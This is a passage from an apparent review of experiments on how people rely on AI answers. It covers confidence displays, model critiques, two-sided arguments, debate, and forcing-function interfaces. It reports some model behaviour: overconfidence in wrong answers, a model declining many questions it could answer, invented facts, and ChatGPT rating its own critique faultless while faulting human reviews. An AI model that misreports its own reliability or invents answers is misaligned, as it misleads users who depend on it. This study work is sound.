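Users can do a rough version of this by asking about each candidate answer in a new chat. Asking for all the candidates at once may not work as well. Mei and colleagues asked reasoning models for their five best guesses with a confidence for each, and found little difference from asking for one answer and a confidence.

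Longer reasoning does not reliably improve a model's calibration. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models matched the experts' level 48.7% of the time, and more reasoning made them more overconfident. When models could use search, their accuracy was 89.3%, which suggests that they had mainly lacked information.

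### How readers respond to a doubt

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which showing people a model's confidence did not clearly help them. The researchers gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw a bar showing how uncertain the model had said it was. Everyone could open links and search the web.

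| | Without the bar | With the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance: accepted a wrong answer | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| Underreliance: rejected a right answer | 17.3% | 23.4% |

Both figures got worse, but the researchers found no significant difference in overall agreement, or in how much agreement depended on whether the answer was right. The bar did not significantly change people's accuracy either, though it made them less confident in their own answers. One likely reason the bar didn't help is that models often state high confidence in wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases.

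A third group, which saw more detail, behaved differently. Their answers were broken into separate claims, each with its own uncertainty score. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web less. People might therefore treat a list of doubts as a substitute for outside checking, when it should encourage them to check.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a preregistered study of 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), some of whom later tested Theta, found that first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the system less and answer more accurately. They attribute the gain in accuracy to reduced overreliance, as people accepted fewer wrong answers, though still some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

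Small changes in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In a simulated trivia task without real model answers, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those with "I am sure it's". If readers respond this strongly, a model that expresses the wrong level of confidence can easily lead them to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one.

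### Doubts about right answers

A model asked "What are you unsure about?" can nearly always name something, so the question can produce doubts about right answers as well as wrong ones. Such a doubt may still be useful if it reveals an assumption the user can check.

As with changed answers after a challenge, a doubt is a warning in itself only if it appears more often with wrong answers. Tran gave Qwen2.5 7B the option of declining to answer trivia questions. It declined on 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly, but also on 62% of those it had twice answered correctly. Suppose a model with those rates gets 80% of 1,000 answers right:

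| | Model declines | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Would have been right (800) | 496 | 304 |
| Would have been wrong (200) | 188 | 12 |
| Share wrong | 27% | 4% |

Only 27% of the answers the model withholds would have been wrong, compared with 20% across all questions. Of the answers it does give, 4% are wrong, but the user loses 496 right answers to avoid 188 wrong ones.

Even a well-calibrated model may still have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model gets 25% of its answers wrong. If it withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of those it gives are wrong, it must discard more than half of its right ones. Out of 100 questions, the user would receive at most 37 right answers, about two wrong ones, and no answer to the rest.

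Developers can improve the trade-off by training models to express less confidence specifically when their answers are wrong. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training made a model much less confident in its wrong answers without making its reasoning less accurate.

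## Showing people critiques, or arguments for and against

A confidence figure shows readers only how doubtful an answer is, while a critique gives a reason for doubt that they may be able to check. Arguments for and against an answer let them weigh both sides. In most of the experiments below, researchers showed people this material without waiting for them to request it, so the results show how it affects people who read it, but not how often people would ask for it.

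### Finding more flaws with a model's help

Before ChatGPT was released, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. The researchers asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Half of the time, people also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

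People listed about 50% more faults with the critiques, but they might have been copying invalid ones from them. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged the readers' criticisms, and considered 71% valid with the critiques and 73% without. The critiques helped people find more real flaws without making them noticeably less accurate, though people still missed more than half of the deliberate ones.

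The critiques also lowered people's opinion of the summaries. For summaries the model had written, people found fault with 54% unaided and 78% with the critiques, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. It is unclear how much of this drop the summaries deserved, because a summary has no answer key. The model had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques people adopted were nitpicks.

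### Flaws that a model recognises but does not state

A critique is less useful if it leaves out problems that the model can detect. To look for such omissions, Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to judge whether an answer contained a flaw. They then compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. The first used the model's yes-or-no judgements. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person (or a program, for puzzles and sums) checked whether the critiques were valid. If the judgements pick better answers than the critiques do, the model has detected flaws that its critiques left out.

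The yes-or-no judgement did better on summaries and logic puzzles, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries did not shrink as models grew larger.

Saunders and colleagues point out that the model could have marked a summary down because it recognised the style of someone whose summaries tended to be poor, without knowing what was wrong with that one. Part of the gap may therefore not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws. The gap may also be quite different in current chatbots, which have had far more training. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a short or mild critique as a sign that an answer has no serious flaws.

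### Real bugs and invented ones

OpenAI tested a stronger model on a harder task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. To get code with known bugs, they paid programmers to insert subtle ones and describe them.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. In a separate test on naturally occurring bugs, raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

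The models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Some reviewers therefore started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were no more comprehensive but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The reviewers often deleted the model's comments but seldom added any, so their main contribution was to filter out bad criticism.

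Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both real bugs and invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many points CriticGPT raised, but did not know which balance of real bugs and false alarms would help reviewers most. A user who asks a chatbot to list everything that could be wrong with an answer is likely to get a longer list with more false alarms to sort through.

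The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater checked the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers that severely. CriticGPT helped people find errors, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged received no large change in rating.

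All of the code in the main tests contained a known bug, so those tests could not measure how often an invented bug would turn a reviewer against working code. Saunders and colleagues had no set of summaries known to be sound, so their experiment has the same limitation. Both experiments are therefore good evidence that critiques help people find faults, but weak evidence of how they affect judgments of correct answers.

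### One critique and its readers

Readers may also give a critique too much weight even when its points are fair, a possibility that a small trial from October 2026 raises but does not settle. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever criticises a scientific paper should not also decide its score. They tried this on one paper, which a machine-learning conference had rejected in 2025 after its four reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique without a score, and four newly recruited people read it and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

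Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored its readers, pulling their judgements towards the points it emphasised. This is plausible, especially as only two of the four looked at the paper itself. But the trial had one paper, four readers and no group that rated the paper without the critique. The original reviewers were different people who each worked from their own reading, while the four readers may have agreed simply because they all received the same list of strengths and weaknesses. The trial also does not show that 5 was a worse rating than 3 or 8.

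The researchers then had ChatGPT check the critiques for faults such as superficiality and inaccuracy. It found at least one in each of the four original human reviews and none in its own critique. It also judged that its own critique supported a score of 8, a clear acceptance, although all four people who read the same text had settled on 5 or 6. One run on one paper can't show how common this is, but the result fits the earlier finding that models are more likely to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. It also suggests that asking a chatbot whether its critique was fair is a weak check.

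All four readers found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought the arrangement improved their work. The fourth, who had consulted the paper, worried that the critique might be biased.

### Arguments for and against a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested two-sided arguments on 80 people, who each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were true, and all came from a game in which players write claims to fool other people. The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16 and showed each group different material. The "search" group read ten Wikipedia passages selected by a program, rather than searching for themselves.

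GPT-3.5, which wrote the explanations, reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows the percentage of claims that people judged correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61 | 49 |
| Search passages | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for and against | 73 | 56 |
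| Search passages, verdict and explanation | 87 | 43 |

The one-sided explanation improved people's accuracy when the model was right and greatly reduced it when the model was wrong. Showing both sides removed that harm, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims the model got wrong, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. Both differences were statistically significant. Weighting the two-sided figures by how often GPT-3.5 was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with reported figures of 74% for the one-sided explanation and 73% for the search passages.

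On the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people who read both arguments did little better than people who saw only the claim (56% against 49%, with 16 people in each group). Reading both arguments seems to have protected people from the model's errors more than it helped them find the truth. The second argument may not explain all of that protection, because people who read both arguments never learned which side the model favoured. A chatbot user who asks for the case against an answer has already seen that answer, and may find it hard to set aside.

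Si and colleagues found that people most often chose between the arguments by comparing how convincing they were (41.8% of cases). In another 26.9%, both arguments supported the same answer because the model had effectively conceded one side, which is a useful sign. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it said that Neptune has 14 moons and that this contradicted the claim, a mistake any careful reader can catch.

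Other false arguments contained no error that a reader could spot without already knowing the facts, as with the explanations about the Mariana Trench. For example, one claim wrongly ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history for wins. The argument in favour repeated that he was third, and the argument against put him fifth. The search passages took longer to read, about 2.5 minutes per claim compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation, but people could check the claim against them.

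### Reasons for and against an exam answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) reports a newer experiment in which the verdict stayed visible. The 125 participants, in five groups of 25, judged answers to difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

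| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |

The pattern resembles the one from 2023. People who read reasons on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only reasons in favour, but also fewer right ones. Compared with people who saw no explanation, they accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanation as the only one to improve both rates, but by their figures the summary of the working did too, by smaller margins. People who read the full working judged 60.4% of answers correctly overall, the same as people who read both sides.

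These differences are uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements. The paper reports no tests of whether such gaps could be due to chance. The best reason to take the differences seriously is that they are in the same direction as in the earlier experiment.

For one of the questions, DeepSeek-R1 correctly evaluated an integral, and a related model had to argue against the answer. It wrote that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, or might get −1 instead of 1 in a later step, but the solution contained neither mistake. A reader who notices that every objection begins with "if" or "might" can discount them, but someone who can't do the calculation may take them for real weaknesses.

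People were poor judges of which explanation helped them. Those shown reasons in favour of the AI's answer called them helpful for understanding it 83% of the time, the highest rate for any kind of explanation, yet this group accepted the most wrong answers. People shown the two-sided explanation called it helpful 72.4% of the time. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals).

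### Two copies of a model before a human judge

In a debate, unlike in those two experiments, each side can reply to the other, which gives the honest side a chance to expose a false statement. Carro and colleagues ran debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The debates had mixed effects on AI judges, and the researchers also tested 507 people in five experiments. Each person chose which statement they believed, read one debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. In a comparison experiment, a single copy of Claude acted as an adviser and argued for one statement, true or false, while the person questioned it.

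| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, unlike the small loss with the adviser. But the adviser did make people more confident. The students whom GPT-4.5 persuaded to change their first answers also became more confident.

The two groups started with different accuracy, which makes debate look somewhat better than it was. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. People who start below 50% on a question with two options will improve if they abandon their first answer and guess. Guessing alone would have raised the debate group from 41.3% to 50%, more than half of its gain. The group's final 57.6% comes from roughly 90 people, judging by the percentages,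 and is not clearly better than guessing.

Combining this group with people who read a debate before discussing it with others gives better evidence. In the combined group, 61.3% were right after reading, a result much less likely to be due to chance. Accuracy was higher, at 75.0%, among judgements held with at least 85% confidence, though only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Discussing the debate with other readers did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

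*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser. After reading debates about disputed factual claims, people were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges given human-like personas did better, at up to 78.5%. Carro and colleagues note that their participants gained more than those in the 2025 experiment, but from a lower starting point.

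### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Earlier debate experiments reached conflicting results, largely because they differed in what the judge and the debaters could see. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates without full access to the text did not help people answer hard reading questions in 2022. In 2023, another team gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate beat a single adviser. In 2024, when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer alone.

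Judges who can't see the text start with accuracy close to chance, so almost any true information from it helps them. In a debate, the opposing debater can check quotations for them and object to misleading ones. A judge with a single adviser has nobody to do this, so comparing debate with an adviser under these conditions shows debate at its best. Judges who already know the subject are much more accurate to begin with, and a debate then has to change their minds instead of supplying missing information. Carro and colleagues suggest that this is why debate did little for most of their AI judges, which probably knew many of the facts from training.

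Hiding the evidence can also mislead the judge, because an invented fact goes unchallenged if the debate is too short for a reply or the opposing debater knows no more than the judge. The two statements about Joe Torre were an extreme case, with one paragraph per side and no second round. A 2026 study cited by Carro and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

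For someone using a chatbot, the more relevant comparison is often between reading two arguments and reading a source. In the 2023 claim-checking experiment, people who read Wikipedia passages did better than those who read both arguments when GPT-3.5 was right (79% against 73%) and about as well when it was wrong (54% against 56%). Arguments on both sides can partly replace a source when the reader has no access to one, but there is little evidence that they work better than a source the reader can open.

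### Right answers lost to doubt

Whether an opposing argument improves a person's decisions depends on how often the AI is right, because the argument affects right and wrong answers alike. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *l* the fall in the share of right answers that people accept, and *g* the fall in the share of wrong answers that they accept. Adding the opposing side then changes the share of answers that people handle correctly by:

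(1 − *a*)*g* − *al*

The break-even accuracy is *g* / (*g* + *l*), the same form as the formula for revision. In the 2023 experiment, moving from one-sided to two-sided explanations gave a *g* of 21 points and an *l* of 14, so the break-even accuracy is 60%. In the 2026 exam experiment, *g* was 11.1 points and *l* was 6.3, so it is about 64%. If the same rates held for an AI with accuracy above the break-even point, people would make more mistakes after reading both sides than after reading only the side in favour.

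If an AI is right 90% of the time, then at the 2023 rates, people judging 1,000 answers would accept 21 fewer wrong ones and reject 126 more right ones. They would reject six more right answers for each wrong one they avoided. At the exam rates, they would reject about five.

That can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. Someone who doubts correct advice about a medicine may only have to phone a pharmacist, while someone who trusts incorrect advice may come to harm. When someone is choosing a film, the two mistakes are about equally bad, and the doubt isn't worth having. The figures also count a rejected right answer as lost, but a user who responds to an objection by looking the matter up can recover most of the right answers, though this takes time.

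The rates will vary from one setting to another. Both experiments used questions hard enough that people could rarely tell which argument was true, and in the 2023 experiment people could no longer see the verdict once the second argument appeared. A bad argument against a right answer should do less harm when readers can check the objection, such as whether 14 is more than 13.

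## Interfaces that make users question an AI suggestion

People can skim a critique as easily as the answer it criticises. A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface meant to prevent this by making users think before they can accept an AI suggestion. Examples include a delay, a question, or a box where users must first enter their own answer.

The idea comes from medicine, where wrong diagnoses often result from bias or from combining information badly rather than from a lack of knowledge. One remedy is to teach doctors about common biases. Another is to interrupt the decision with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or an instruction to rule out an alternative. In 2003, Pat Croskerry called these interruptions "cognitive forcing strategies". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that they improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases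 does.

An online experiment tested forcing functions on AI suggestions. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

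The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance, but in cases where the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same, which implies that people chose correctly slightly less often when the AI was right, about 67% of the time instead of 72% by a rough calculation from these averages. At those rates, forcing functions would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 80% of the time.

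When the AI was wrong, people did best with the forcing functions, the designs they liked and trusted least. Even so, when asked whether they would like to use the system often, they gave the forcing functions an average of 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the ordinary designs and 3.13 for working without AI. The difference between the forcing functions and the ordinary designs could be due to chance.

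Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing functions mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. This holds for the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. For the first choice alone, the gains when the AI was wrong were similar, at 21 percentage points for people with a high need for cognition and 17 for the rest.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

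Users may benefit from answering first because a suggestion can act as an anchor. Someone who sees £80 before thinking about the coat may look for reasons why £80 is right, whereas someone who has already worked out £75 will notice the disagreement and have a reason to look into it. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation.

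In their own experiment, they found no significant differences between the three forcing functions, so it doesn't show that answering first is better than the other two. However, only about 50 people used each one, too few to detect a small difference. The benefit may come partly from the delay, since people who have to wait may start working on the problem anyway.

Answering first may also be a poor use of limited time. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which early access to a language model helped people's critical thinking under time pressure, but could harm it when they had enough time.

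*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that require a contribution from the user before they give more help. One is for discussing paintings, with questions such as whether the user's interpretation changes on learning that the artist worked during a revolution. The other helps developers of AI products identify privacy risks. Users often paused to consider their own views, and more specific contributions often led to more useful replies. But some users who preferred to work out their own ideas first then made little use of features that could have shown them what they had missed. These observations come from about a dozen users of each tool, so they can't show whether the requirement improved anyone's judgement.

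A chatbot user can follow the same practice by writing down an answer before asking the question. It is better to leave that answer out of the message, because models tend to move towards an opinion the user has stated. The user can then compare two answers reached separately.

### A critique beside each suggestion

A milder approach is to show people a critique without making them respond to it. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that people who use AI at work may accept an adequate result without applying their own judgement, and that this is a greater risk than factual errors. Many tasks, such as summarising a document or choosing whom to interview, have no single right answer. As a remedy, they propose showing users short critiques called "provocations".

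Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested these at Microsoft Research with 24 people. Each participant used an AI tool to shortlist either charities applying for grants or films for a family evening of bad movies. The tool resembled a spreadsheet, with cards beside the data. Each card showed a factor the user might consider, a rule for applying it and a rating of its importance. Users could edit or ignore a card, or apply it to reorder the list.

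Half of the participants also saw a critique of one or two sentences in a yellow box on each card. For example, one card in the charity task suggested favouring larger grants. Its critique began, "Larger grants may not always mean more impact on children", and advised the user to consider the project's efficiency and scope too. One participant at first took a critique for a mere warning, but later said the critiques had helped counter an assumption that a grant's impact rises in proportion to its size.

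From interviews and from what participants said as they worked, Drosos and colleagues identified five factors that shaped people's reactions:

- **Urgency.** People expected to ignore critiques when they were in a hurry.
- **Importance.** They took critiques more seriously when awarding grants than when choosing films.
- **Expertise.** A newcomer to charity funding valued the point that new charities may have no track record, while people who knew a subject often learned nothing new.
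- **Actionability.** Some wanted a change they could make with one click, but others found a critique useful even when it only left them with more questions.
- **Responsibility.** People differed over which decisions were theirs to check, and wanted the final say without having to think about everything.

This evidence is qualitative and does not show that the critiques led to better decisions. There was no correct shortlist to compare people's choices with. People who saw critiques produced more varied lists, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a more varied list is not necessarily a better one. The researchers had also asked everyone to think aloud about each card, so people who saw a critique on the card had one more thing to comment on. With 12 people in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect in the questionnaires.

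The significant questionnaire results suggest that critiques may have reassured people. Those who saw critiques agreed less strongly that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.08 out of 5, compared with 4.08) and that they needed to understand the data. They agreed more strongly that the system "provides security". Only four of the 42 questions showed significant differences, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. Still, all four differences point towards reassurance, and they fit the concern that users may treat a critique as a sign that someone has already done the checking.

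### Questions about an AI's plan

An experiment from January 2026 went further by making people answer questions and by measuring overreliance. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article, and the drafts based on those plans. To measure overreliance, the researchers put a deliberate error, such as a missing step, in three of the five plans, and each error carried over into the draft.

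Before giving their final verdict, people in one group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed about the project. They could pick from options that GPT-4o had written or enter their own. A second group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The researchers then checked whether people had identified the error in their written feedback, or had correctly reported that there was none.

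| Questions | People | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | In between | Highest | Third |
| Assumptions | 45 | Lowest | Lowest | Highest |
| "What if" | 50 | Highest | Second highest | Lowest |
| Both | 59 | In between | Second lowest | Second |

The assumption questions worked best on every measure, but only two differences were statistically significant. People who answered them overrelied less and gave more accurate feedback than people who answered the "what if" questions. The reported effect size implies a gap in overreliance of at most about 20 percentage points. No group differed significantly from the people who had no questions and only clicked "Proceed". The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for choosing assumption questions over "what if" questions than for adding either kind.

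A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reports accuracy of 33% for the assumption group, 52% for people without questions and 58% for the "what if" group. These figures are most likely error rates, because the order of the tasks is also reversed and the researchers interpret the assumption group's low figure as a good result. If they are error rates, the adjusted analysis supports the original ranking, but its tests conflict on whether the assumption questions were better than no questions.

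The group sizes are another reason for caution. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started out almost equal in size, but about a quarter of the assumption group must have left before the end. Those who stayed may have been more careful. The questions may not have driven people away, since the group that answered both kinds lost hardly anyone.

Answering both kinds of question had no measurable benefit over answering one, although people rated the combination the most helpful. The researchers describe the "what if" questions as seeming more helpful than the assumption questions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumption questions and four the "what if" questions. People's views of what was helpful therefore poorly predicted what reduced their errors,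 as with explanations of exam answers.

The assumption questions may have worked better because people could check an assumption against the task. One interviewee, who had not known how to begin checking a draft, noticed that the AI had assumed access to information the task did not provide. A "what if" question requires people to imagine a change and trace its consequences through the plan, which one interviewee called "more mental work than I expected". It may also lead them away from the error, because they can focus on a step that would cause trouble if it failed when the error is elsewhere in the plan.

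### Reading a critique and producing one

Readers can learn from a critique, for example that a new charity may have no track record, but they can also accept or dismiss it without much thought. People who have to come up with their own critique must examine the answer, but they can only use what they already know or can find out, so someone who knows nothing about charities may examine a plan closely and still miss the problem.

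An AI can also ask a question that leads the user to the fault. In the coat example, it could explain that the discount applies to the raised price, or ask, "What is 25% of £100?" *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared these two approaches. According to a summary from the MIT Media Lab, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Some received explanations framed as questions, some ordinary AI explanations, and some no feedback. The questions made people significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either alternative, and more inclined to check information against other sources.

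This is good evidence that asking can work better than telling, at least for logic, where a reader can find the flaw just by thinking. The AI chose which questions to ask, so the people answering them did not have to find the flaw by themselves.

None of these experiments directly compared giving people a finished critique with having them write their own critique of the same answer. The assumption questions fell in between, because people had to think about the plan but could choose from a list of assumptions. These questions worked better than the more demanding "what if" questions, which suggests that making people do more of the work isn't always better. However, writing a reason against an answer did improve people's calibration in the 1980 experiment by Koriat and colleagues, though participants were criticising their own answers rather than an AI's.

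### The cost of friction

All of these designs can slow people down. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested six ways of adding friction to a chatbot with 24 people who used it for writing. Friction consistently increased the time they took and their perceived workload. It also strengthened their sense that the work was their own, but its effects on memory varied between designs. People changed how they worked in response to the friction, so designers can't assume that an added step will keep having its intended effect.

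Users may also learn to dismiss the critiques without reading them. Participants in the shortlisting experiment compared the critiques to cookie notices and licence agreements, and one was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it". Experts may lose patience sooner. Von Davier and colleagues report that some of those who used the painting and privacy tools found the questions condescending or redundant, and that people who expected the AI to do the work for them resisted having to contribute.

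Participants in the plan-review experiment showed little sign of clicking through. On average, they answered assumption questions about more than one step, although they only had to answer one. But the session lasted about an hour, and the researchers offered a bonus for good feedback. The shortlisting sessions took 90 minutes and the meal experiment about 15. None of these experiments was long enough to show whether people would still read the questions after seeing them every working day for a month.

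The closest evidence on longer use comes from *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), which describes a tool that asked actors questions about their writing instead of writing for them. After losing access to the tool, the actors reported still remembering its style of questioning or asking themselves similar questions, with an average of 4.87 on a seven-point scale. The paper calls this a lasting habit, which is a generous reading of a self-reported score less than one point above the middle of the scale. The tool also made the writing feel less burdensome, which shows that questions aren't always an unwelcome interruption, especially when the user would otherwise start from a blank page.

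Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would save time and might keep people from getting used to them. Choosing those cases is difficult because it requires some sign that the AI is likely to be wrong, and a model's stated confidence is often high when its answer is wrong. A simpler rule is to use a forcing function only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

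## What happens to people's own reasoning after AI help

Interfaces that force people to reflect can change how they judge a suggestion while it is on the screen, but testing for dependence requires having people think without the AI. Most experiments that do this let people use a chatbot as they liked, and none required them to ask for a critique. They still show how much people's own reasoning can suffer after AI help, and they offer some clues about whether using the AI critically prevents this.

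### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know an answer when an AI offers one. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong. The researchers had picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model tended to invent them.

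In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people with access to it declined 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the effect was just as large.

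When no money depended on accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. Some people with AI must have given up an answer they knew, or could have reached, for the AI's wrong one, because merely guessing on questions they would otherwise have declined could not have reduced their number of right answers. People with AI were also far more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 for people without it, in the one experiment that measured confidence.

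These results are from the 843 participants in the fourth of the five experiments. In three of the experiments, the researchers offered half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining to answer. Those playing for money saw a reminder of this rule with each question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right and declined answers.

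| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Payment partly solved this problem. With payment, people with AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But at these rates, they would still lose 36 cents in total, while people without AI would lose three cents and anyone who declined every question would lose nothing. Payment improved the accuracy of people with AI in all three experiments, though in one it did not significantly change how often they declined.

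### Why wrong advice cannot show the net effect

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately had the AI give wrong advice. When an AI is usually right, following it is sensible, so an experimenter can't easily tell whether people who follow it are delegating well or failing to think. Wrong advice removes that ambiguity, but it also means the experiments can't show whether AI makes people more or less accurate overall.

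If the people in the table had copied every answer from an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have stopped saying "I don't know" but got 90% of the questions right, instead of the 28% they managed alone. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. Even on these six questions, the result depends on the model. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly, although all three failed to name the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

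The headline *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) omits this condition. The experiments are more informative about the minority of questions that a good chatbot gets wrong. If people treat those answers as these participants did, they will seldom admit that they don't know. Participants still had the AI when they answered, so this is evidence of overreliance. To study dependence, researchers have to test people after taking the AI away.

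### After the AI disappears

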